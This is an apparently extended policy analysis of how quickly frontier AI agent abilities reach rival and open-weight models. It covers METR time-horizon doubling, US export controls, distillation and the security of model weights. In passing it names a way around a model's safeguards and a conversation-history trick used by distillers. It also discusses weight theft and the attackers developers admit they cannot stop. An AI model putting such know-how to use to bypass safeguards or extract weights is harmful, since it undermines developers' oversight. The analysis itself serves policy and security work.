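Only companies developing rival agents need to know how to train one, and the rest can use any model that is good enough. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. If so, a longer lag for agents would protect the leading developers' income mainly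 from the hardest work.

Small groups, such as criminals and militants, lack the computing power to train a frontier model, even if every method were public. They depend on what others sell or publish, and some use closed models rather than wait for open weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use mostly closed AI to plan attacks. Users like these face almost no lag, and the developer's monitoring is the main restraint on them. When that monitoring works, an open release matters to them because they can run the model without it.

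### From months to task length

A lag in months can be converted into a gap in the length of task that models can handle. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for the evaluation group METR that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the leaders' horizon doubles every *D* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leaders can handle tasks longer by a factor of

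$$2^{L/D}$$

For example, a lag of 4 months and a doubling time of 3.6 months give a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2.

Other doubling times give smaller factors. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeats the finding that horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for security tasks, based on the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The Lyptus Research study of attacks found a doubling time of 5.7 months.

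| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (software, latest) | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 4.7 months (security, AISI) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 5.7 months (security, Lyptus) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 7 months (software, 2019 to 2025) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Based on the first row of the table, a follower seven months behind would have a horizon of about seven hours, and one ten months behind about four hours.

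When followers were seven months behind, the leaders' models used to handle tasks twice as long as theirs could, and now handle tasks almost four times as long. Followers can therefore stay seven months behind while the gap in what their models can do widens.

The factors are more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the factor for a seven-month lag between 3.4 and 4.5. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

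The same proportional increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the problem affects comparisons with older models more than comparisons between today's leaders and their closest followers.

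The hours are also a poor guide to performance in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. In messy real work, the horizon of a follower's model might shrink more or less than that of a leader's, but nobody has published the comparison.

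### What the lag buys in time

Suppose models become dangerous at a fixed level, say when they can complete 40-hour attacks. Both that threshold and the assumption that attack horizons match software horizons are invented. If the leaders' horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach the threshold in two months. A follower four months behind would reach it after six months, and one seven months behind after nine.

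The doubling time affects when the leaders reach the threshold, but not the lag before followers reach it. If agentic ability takes three months longer to spread than narrow skills, defenders get three extra months to prepare for each new danger. Faster progress widens the gap in task length between leaders and followers but doesn't give defenders more time.

This calculation assumes a constant lag, but a sudden advance at the frontier can break that assumption. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in security. Followers who stayed four months behind the trend would have needed about 11 months to match Mythos Preview. But AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched only six and a half months after Mythos Preview, performed comparably to the newer Mythos 5.

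### The preparation window

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but its estimate for mid-2026 was shorter, at 4 to 7 months. The upper end comes from the long attacks on simulated networks, so the slower spread of agentic ability, if it is real, gave defenders two or three more months.

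The best-known estimate of the window comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On 5 May 2026, he guessed that other AI developers were one to three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). He said this left roughly the same amount of time to repair the flaws that Mythos had found. Mythos had found tens of thousands, including almost 300 in the Firefox browser, where three months earlier a previous model had found about 20. Anthropic had kept most of the flaws secret because software makers had fixed only a small fraction.

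Amodei argues in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* that defenders could end up better off than before, because software contains a limited number of flaws and models like Mythos can help write safer code. Anthropic also tried to give defenders a head start by first offering Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, including Amazon, Google and JPMorgan Chase, in a consortium called Project Glasswing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*.

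Counting from the day Amodei spoke, the window should have closed between November 2026 and May 2027. The earlier date was about right for Mythos Preview's general level, which Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have matched by early November. But even that date was too late for building sophisticated attacks from start to finish, because GLM-5.3, which could do this, was released less than four months after Amodei's remarks.

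Some reactions to Chinese releases confused the lag in coding with the lag in dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 appeared ten weeks after Amodei's estimate, which was about security, and Axios presented it as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Kimi K3 was strongest in coding, and it completed 11 fewer steps on AISI's network than the best US models, so its release was weak evidence against his estimate.

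GLM-5.2 had a similar reception in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model could match Claude Opus 4.8's agentic abilities, but AISI later found its security skills closer to those of Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The article also reported a warning from leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

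A lag of a few months helps only if defenders can patch their systems in that time. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said on the same stage as Amodei that companies used to have a week or two to install a patch, and that it now had to be "like minutes".

### Open models in defenders' hands

The case for a preparation window rests on the danger arriving with open release. Supporters of open models reply that this is also when most defenders get a capable tool. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web.

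Open models have practical advantages for this work. A company can run one on its own machines without sending data about its weaknesses to anyone, and can adapt it to its own software. AISI adds that the provider cannot change or withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. SaferAI's trouble with Claude Opus 4.7 suggests another advantage, since a closed model that refuses to carry out attacks may also refuse to help a company test its own defences.

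Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do. This seems right for organisations with old equipment and few technical staff, which would struggle to use any model, free or paid. It is less convincing for software makers, who can fix a flaw once for all their users, although users still have to install the fix.

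Much depends on who has access before the open release. If only a few dozen large organisations can use the best closed model, a longer lag gives everyone else more time but no better tools. The Stimson Center argues that restricting access does more harm than good in the long run. Amodei takes a middle position. According to Semafor, he has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but that developers of all powerful models, open or closed, should have them tested.

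### Do armed forces add their own delay?

Armed forces can take much longer to adopt a model than rival developers take to match it. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argued that adopting a new way of fighting takes both money and the capacity to change recruiting, training and operations. Britain, for example, invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy was committed to battleships and at first used carrier planes mostly to spot targets for those ships. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could serve as a moving airfield.

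On this theory, many armed forces should get commercial software quickly but reorganise more slowly. Horowitz thought an early lead would last longer in systems without a civilian equivalent, such as software that coordinates a whole battle.

Recent American experience fits this fairly well. Adoption has been quick where a model could be added to an existing system. The Pentagon already used a targeting system called Maven. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes an official who said that image recognition had raised Maven's output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, cautions that the faster pace of strikes on Iran brought no strategic success and did not change how the United States fights.

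Elsewhere the Pentagon has struggled to meet its own deadlines. In January 2026 it ordered its staff to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and that no official in a mid-2026 survey reported a time under six months. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Even finished software can go unused. Steckler describes a warship captain who put off installing an AI update during fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024 because of doubts about using it in combat.

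Faster adoption can easily outweigh a lead in models. If the leading country needs 18 months to put a new ability into service and a rival needs 12, a rival four months behind in models will have it in service two months earlier. The Cipher Brief goes further and calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" for military purposes.

The delay should be shorter for cyber operations, which need no new vehicles or factories. Steckler expects software-only tools to be simpler to build and scale than autonomous drones, though they still face institutional resistance. War can also shorten the delay. Steckler thinks a total war with an equal opponent would lower most of the barriers, but he doesn't think the United States could quickly replace the Chinese parts in its drones. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, likewise blames institutions rather than technology for slow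 American adoption, and treats Ukraine as a separate system shaped by war.

Small groups such as criminal gangs avoid most of this delay because they don't have to pass a certification process or rewrite doctrine before trying a new model.

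## What export controls can and cannot hold back

US export controls in late 2026 restrict chips far more than know-how. They therefore target the leaders' advantage in agents if it comes from computing power, but mostly miss it if it comes from unpublished engineering knowledge. Extending the controls to that knowledge would mean restricting foreign researchers and published papers, which American developers also depend on.

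Export controls mostly work through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence, and for which countries. The rules exempt software and technical knowledge published for anyone to copy, so they don't cover research papers or open-weight models.

| What a control could cover | US law in December 2026 | What escapes |
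|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences for advanced chips going to China, or to data centres that rent many of them to Chinese companies | Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and small rentals |
| Weights | No rule written specifically for them | Open weights and all foreign models |
| Use of a hosted model | Traditionally not an export, though Commerce treated it as one in June 2026 | Ordinary use, including for distillation |
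| Training data and services | Limits on selling Americans' personal data | Most training environments |
| Know-how passed to foreign nationals | Licences for controlled technology | Published methods and general skill |

### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it loosened its policy for certain chips in January 2026. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security judges each licence application for these chips separately, where it previously presumed that it would refuse. It also attaches conditions to the sales. For example, the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment.

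BIS also tightened the rules in May 2026 by confirming that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need licences wherever they operate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). But Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

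A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this loophole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- **Data centres.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
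- **Threshold.** The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- **Existing customers.** Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies.
- **Other countries.** Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because BIS thinks chips could be diverted from there. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the sale.

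The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. It should therefore be hard to rent enough chips for a frontier training run, which needs thousands working together. Developers spend most of their computing power on experiments, which are easier to spread across unconnected sites. So the rule may do less to hinder the trial and error through which teams acquire know-how.

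### Weights

The US Commerce Department never enforced the only US rule written specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, required licences for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but the control on weights remained formally in place until the November 2026 rule removed it. Until then, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply.

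The 2025 rule would have done little to slow the spread of agents to people who download models, even if Commerce had enforced it. The rule did not cover open weights, and the best of those come from Chinese developers. It could have stopped an American company from sending closed weights to a foreign partner without a licence, but the licence requirement would not have stopped someone from stealing them.

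### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser, two critics of the policy, write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model.

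Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to a Reuters report by Freifeld. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws, a task other public models could also do. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

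Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce sends such letters to chip companies fairly often, but had never sent one this broad. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter relied on two powers, one to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other to require a licence where goods or technology might reach foreign military intelligence.

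Critics questioned whether using a model counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that users receive a model's output, while the letter restricted the model itself. BIS had also previously said that potential access to a technology did not alone count as receiving it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as expanding export law to cover mere use. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about the order on 18 June, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

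Commerce first let some trusted partners use the models, then lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic restored access by the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Commerce dropped the order without resolving whether it had the power to issue it.

The episode lasted 18 days, too short to show whether restricting access slows followers down. A longer ban might make distillation harder, but only if Anthropic could catch people who lie about their identity. Anthropic would also have to deal with indirect use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that foreign staff might be using the models through other software without anyone planning it.

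### Know-how passed to foreign nationals

If a company in the United States shows controlled technology to an employee from another country, the law can treat this as an export to that country, known as a deemed export. The rule doesn't normally apply to employees with permanent residence.

Deemed-export rules matter for chip design, where the government controls much of the technology. They seem to do little to restrict agent training, because US controls do not specifically list its methods. The Commerce Department could add these methods to its list, but published ones would still be exempt. It would also be hard to prove that someone had shared a secret that can be explained in a few sentences, or to define what a licence for sharing good judgement should cover.

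The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the 2018 export-control law also covers certain high-risk activities by Americans. A rule based on that provision might stop an American engineer from advising a Chinese developer even if no controlled item crossed a border, but it would not cover a Chinese engineer who returned home.

Tighter rules on people could harm the leaders more than their rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the research group MacroPolo, which found that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They add that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading developers are foreign-born. That figure overstates how many would need licences, since many are citizens or permanent residents. But even a rule that affected a small share of them could drive away people whose experience it was meant to keep in the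 country.

### Distillation

By October 2026, the US government had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put any company on its Entity List over it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). American suppliers need a licence to export to companies on that list. Being listed doesn't necessarily stop a company from making progress. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025 for reasons other than distillation, and Z.ai has released all its GLM-5 models since then.

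Congress was considering several proposals:

- **Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.** Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass this House bill in mid-November. Hansen argues that it would buy the United States time to develop its models safely.
- **Federal guidance.** A bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advise companies on preventing distillation. One sponsor told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.
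- **Wider controls.** In August two senators proposed four bills to tighten export controls, monitor China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from espionage, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

For now, developers mostly protect themselves against distillation. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, a technique that had helped distillers extract the model's reasoning.

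Effective limits on distillation would probably slow the spread of narrow skills more than that of agentic capabilities, because imitation works better for short problems. Followers would take longer to catch up on both, but the difference between the two lags would shrink. A successful policy could therefore weaken the apparent support for the claim that agentic capabilities spread more slowly.

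### Sales of training environments

Stopping sales of training environments would affect agents more directly. The US Justice Department already bars companies from selling Americans' personal data in bulk to China, but Dagher points out that the rule excludes data that isn't about individuals, such as a simulated office used to train a model.

Dagher wants the president to extend the rule to "AI development services". Suppliers could not sell to listed Chinese developers, and would have to check who owns their other customers and what those customers plan to train. The rule would exempt environments that anyone can download, partly to avoid conflicting with constitutional free speech protections.

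Dagher thinks this would be easier to enforce than limits on using a model, because data suppliers have only a few large customers. By one industry count, four American companies have more than 75% of the market. Existing law also offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties, which could tempt some of the industry's tens of thousands of contractors to report violations.

A ban should also cost some American suppliers little. Mercor, for example, gets very little of its revenue from China. The benefit of a ban is harder to estimate because nobody has measured how much American environments improved Chinese agents.

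Huxiu estimates that Chinese suppliers are at most a year behind, and a ban would bring them new customers. A ban might therefore delay followers by several months in fields such as law and accounting, where there are few public environments, and by much less in coding. China may impose its own limits. Dagher reports that China's commerce ministry has consulted developers about restricting transfers of their key training data abroad.

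### Which control would protect a lead in agents?

If computing power keeps the leaders ahead, chip controls are the best option. They should also slow agents more than narrow skills, because training an agent takes many long attempts at each task. The effect would be delayed, since followers can keep using the chips they already have. But four years of US chip controls did not stop Moonshot from getting within two months of the leaders in coding agents with Kimi K3.

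Know-how is much harder to control because no single piece of it is essential to every agent, whereas nuclear supply controls could target materials that every bomb needs. Restricting publication would be particularly unattractive. The leading American developers already keep their best methods private, while DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs outside US jurisdiction. Limits on American papers would mainly affect universities and companies such as Nvidia, whose research also helps American developers. Among controls on know-how, a ban on selling environments seems to have the fewest drawbacks.

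If agents spread as quickly as narrow skills, governments should not expect any control to delay agents longer than it delays narrow skills. In coding, agents already seem to spread that quickly. In security, AISI's tests suggest that agents may take about two months longer to spread, but this estimate is too uncertain to rely on, so it would be safer to plan for the shorter lag.

### The dispute over whether controls work

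Supporters of chip controls think Chinese developers would be closer to the frontier without them. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic, one such supporter, called for tighter controls in July 2026, arguing that its Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Dagher cites a CNAS finding that distillation lets Chinese developers save their limited computing power for other work. This suggests that the shortage of computing power is real, but that they can partly get around it.

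Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening controls. They argue that the controls pushed China to build cheaper models, give them away and develop its own chips.

The measurements don't clearly support their claim about the gap. AISI found that the lag in security had shortened, but Dborin found that the average lag was fairly steady, and the study of 17 tests found a widening gap. Even if the gap had narrowed everywhere, it might have narrowed faster without controls.

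The evidence that controls encourage Chinese substitutes is stronger, though still mixed. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that when the United States allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, even though it was better than domestic chips. They see this as a sign that China is not racing to build the most capable AI at any cost. It also suggests that China now wants its own chips whether or not American ones are available, so lifting the controls might not reverse the shift to domestic chips. Part of Chinese developers' chip shortage is therefore their own government's choice.

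Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to Chinese open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter, which rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. But low prices and open weights could explain much of this growth, and popularity doesn't show how close a model is to the frontier.

Their case is most convincing on access to models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as available across borders. Z.ai must have already trained the model, so the order cannot have created this competitor, but it gave foreign customers a reason to try it. The 18-day interruption gained the United States almost nothing compared with a lag of several months, and it showed foreign customers that they could lose access overnight.

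The November rule on rented chips may provide better evidence about chip controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips. If the rule reduces Chinese developers' computing power in 2027, and their agents then fall further behind while their exam scores keep up, computing power will look like the main source of the leaders' advantage in agents. If their agents keep pace despite the reduction, chip controls will look less useful for protecting that advantage.

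## What protecting model weights can and cannot hold back

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its finished abilities at once, without having to learn how the developer produced them. Protecting weights therefore matters most for abilities that rivals would take longest to build themselves, which would include agentic ability if it depends on tacit knowledge. But Anthropic says no leading developer can yet keep out the most capable state attackers. Protecting weights also doesn't stop rivals from training or publishing their own models.

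### What a thief gains

RAND, a US research organisation, studied the theft of model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights would need only computers to run the model and a description of its basic design, which the weights might reveal. RAND estimated that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

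Having a model's weights is also different from having unauthorised access to the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's summary of Anthropic's own report, describes how contractors at data-labelling companies gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They had access for about two weeks, but Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done if they had taken the weights.

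A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stealing weights with stealing unpublished methods and design know-how. Stolen weights give the thief a capability they can use immediately. A stolen method can improve several generations of models, but only for someone with enough computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without these could still sell the method to someone who has them.

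The table applies this comparison to training code and staff knowledge as well. The entries are rough judgements.

| What is taken | What it yields | What the taker still needs | How long it stays useful | How hard it is to take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished ability | Computers to run the model, and a harness | Months for a rival developer, possibly longer for misuse | Hard, if the developer keeps the file on a few guarded servers |
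| Training code and records | A way to repeat much of the training | Computing power, data and engineers | Perhaps several generations of models | Easier, because many staff work with them |
| A short secret | One improvement | The same, plus the rest of the recipe | Weeks to years | Easy, because one person can remember it |
| Staff judgement | Better decisions about the next model | The same, plus time to build a team | Years | Hard, because it moves only with the person or through long contact |

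Weights are the most immediately useful of these but also the easiest to guard. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to copy them. For methods, by contrast, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable one is and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is simple enough to reveal in a casual conversation.

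### How long stolen weights keep their value

Stealing a leader's weights saves a rival developer roughly the time it would otherwise have needed to reach the same level. Suppose followers need four months to match the leader's narrow skill and six months to match its agents. Stealing the weights on the day the leader finishes training would save them that much time. If tacit knowledge meant that followers needed two years to match the agents, the theft would save two years.

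Weight theft therefore matters more the more an ability depends on tacit knowledge, because the weights are the only part of the developer's work that can transfer the ability without the people who have that knowledge.

Given the lags measured in late 2026, stealing a model's weights would save a rival about three to seven months, minus the time needed to steal them and set up the model. It could save more if the developer had not yet released the model. Restricting a release can also give rivals a reason to steal. Lohn pointed out in April 2026 that outsiders could not test Mythos, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

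This advantage fades as leading developers build better models. The thief has the current model but not the training environments, graders or experience from failed experiments that its developer will use for the next one. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then seven months after the theft the leaders' models will handle tasks almost four times as long as the stolen model can. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or do the engineering.

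A stolen model could help with that engineering. The thief could adapt it, have it write code, or distil it without risking an account ban. A developer that already trains strong models would benefit most, because it has the staff and computers to use this help. The advantage might then last somewhat longer than the original lag, though today's models cannot replace experienced researchers.

The risk of misuse from a stolen model lasts as long as defenders remain exposed to what it can do, even if better models exist. Software makers can gradually fix the flaws the model finds. Its help with biological weapons would probably stay dangerous for longer, because no defence against them works as quickly as a software patch.

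### The RAND security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. Higher levels also require more independent layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Not specified |
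| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 8 |

The experts largely agreed about what the first two levels required, but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people.

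In 2024 RAND judged SL5, the top security level, "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Since then, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has described a secure facility that a developer could build with existing technology to run models. But its limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make it unsuitable for most commercial use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now offers a first set of detailed requirements for SL5.

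### Where developers say they stand

Developers have not made their actual security levels public, as the speaker in the Far.ai talk *Security* points out. Outsiders have to infer them from what companies say about the attackers they can stop.

Anthropic has published one of the more detailed accounts. In May 2025 Anthropic announced measures to protect its most capable models' weights from attackers not backed by a state. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described much the same aim and listed the attackers it did not claim to stop:

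- state programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten other groups with state-level resources
- insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

The August report also excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic's stated aim had therefore barely changed in 15 months, while its models had become much more capable.

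The Attack Surface AI newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. This may be too generous to Anthropic, because SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, and Anthropic does not claim to protect against the insiders best placed to reach the weights.

Other developers' public claims are less specific. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, by August 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, like Anthropic, were saying their security would stop extremists from stealing weights. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. AI Lab Watch criticises the framework for giving few details and no way to hold the company to account. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes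 lacked independent audits.

Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to reach a particular security level. It used to promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once models can, for example, replace large teams of AI researchers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone because, if it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

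This argument is somewhat persuasive for weight theft. If several developers have similar models, a government can target the one with the weakest security, so one company's expensive defences may do little to protect the public. But without a binding commitment, Anthropic faces less pressure to improve its security.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as developers close off easier routes such as distillation. Policies against distillation could therefore increase the need for better security. Lohn says that California's and New York's AI laws contain only general requirements for cyber defence, and wants Congress, before giving developers public support, to require assurances that they can protect their technology.

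### When know-how becomes a file

As companies write down their engineers' experience for AI agents to use, know-how becomes easier to steal. Lohn gives the example of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. Even with stolen designs, a rival would struggle to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of experience, which engineers have mostly carried in their heads.

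Lohn was describing business in general, but the argument may apply especially well to AI developers. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development so that AI can search them for security threats and misconduct. These records should make the company easier to oversee, but they could also show a thief which experiments failed and how the staff responded. If agents did much of the work, their transcripts might record the reasons for decisions, which ordinary logs often leave out.

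If Lohn is right, tacit knowledge will protect the leaders less over time, and protecting only the weights will not be enough. The change could be slow, though. The nuclear weapons designer who tried to put professional judgement into a textbook found that the subject changed too quickly. Thieves would also need enough computing power to use what they learned from the records. No public experiment has shown how much of a frontier developer's skill another team could recover from the developer's records.

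### Trade-secret cases

The law can punish people who take files, but usually long after a lead of a few months would have disappeared. Two well-known American cases involved former Google engineers:

- **Anthony Levandowski.** Levandowski worked on Google's self-driving cars before joining Uber. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, sued Uber in February 2017. Uber settled a year later for shares then worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret in 2020 and received an 18-month prison sentence, but President Trump granted a pardon in January 2021.
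- **Linwei Ding.** In March 2024 prosecutors accused Ding of taking confidential files about the data centres Google uses to train AI models. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Both cases show that courts can act when someone takes identifiable documents, which may deter others, though neither case was about model weights. It is much harder to stop an engineer from using general skill and judgement in a new job. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor.

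### What security cannot reach

Even perfect security protects only the developer's own model weights. RAND excluded published models from its study because guarding individual copies of them has no value. Protecting weights also becomes less useful when another developer independently builds a model with similar abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, so protecting Mythos 5's weights could keep that level of ability for only about five months from people who download models.

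Protecting know-how can also slow the developer down. At the highest levels of protection Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, a company would ban remote work on its most sensitive methods, restrict travel and perhaps house staff on site. It would also bar anyone from working on more than one of its most secret projects, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy hindered learning in biological weapons programmes for similar reasons. If these rules slowed research enough, the company could lose some of the lead it was trying to protect.

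Secrecy about methods can harm safety research too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give it as an example of a method that would have been valuable to steal before publication. But it also helps developers make models behave as intended, so keeping it secret would have withheld a safety technique from everyone else. Anthropic reports that researchers cited its paper on Constitutional AI, one of its main methods for shaping models' behaviour, more than 1,000 times in 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that this count overstates how many researchers were looking for dangerous behaviour in its models.

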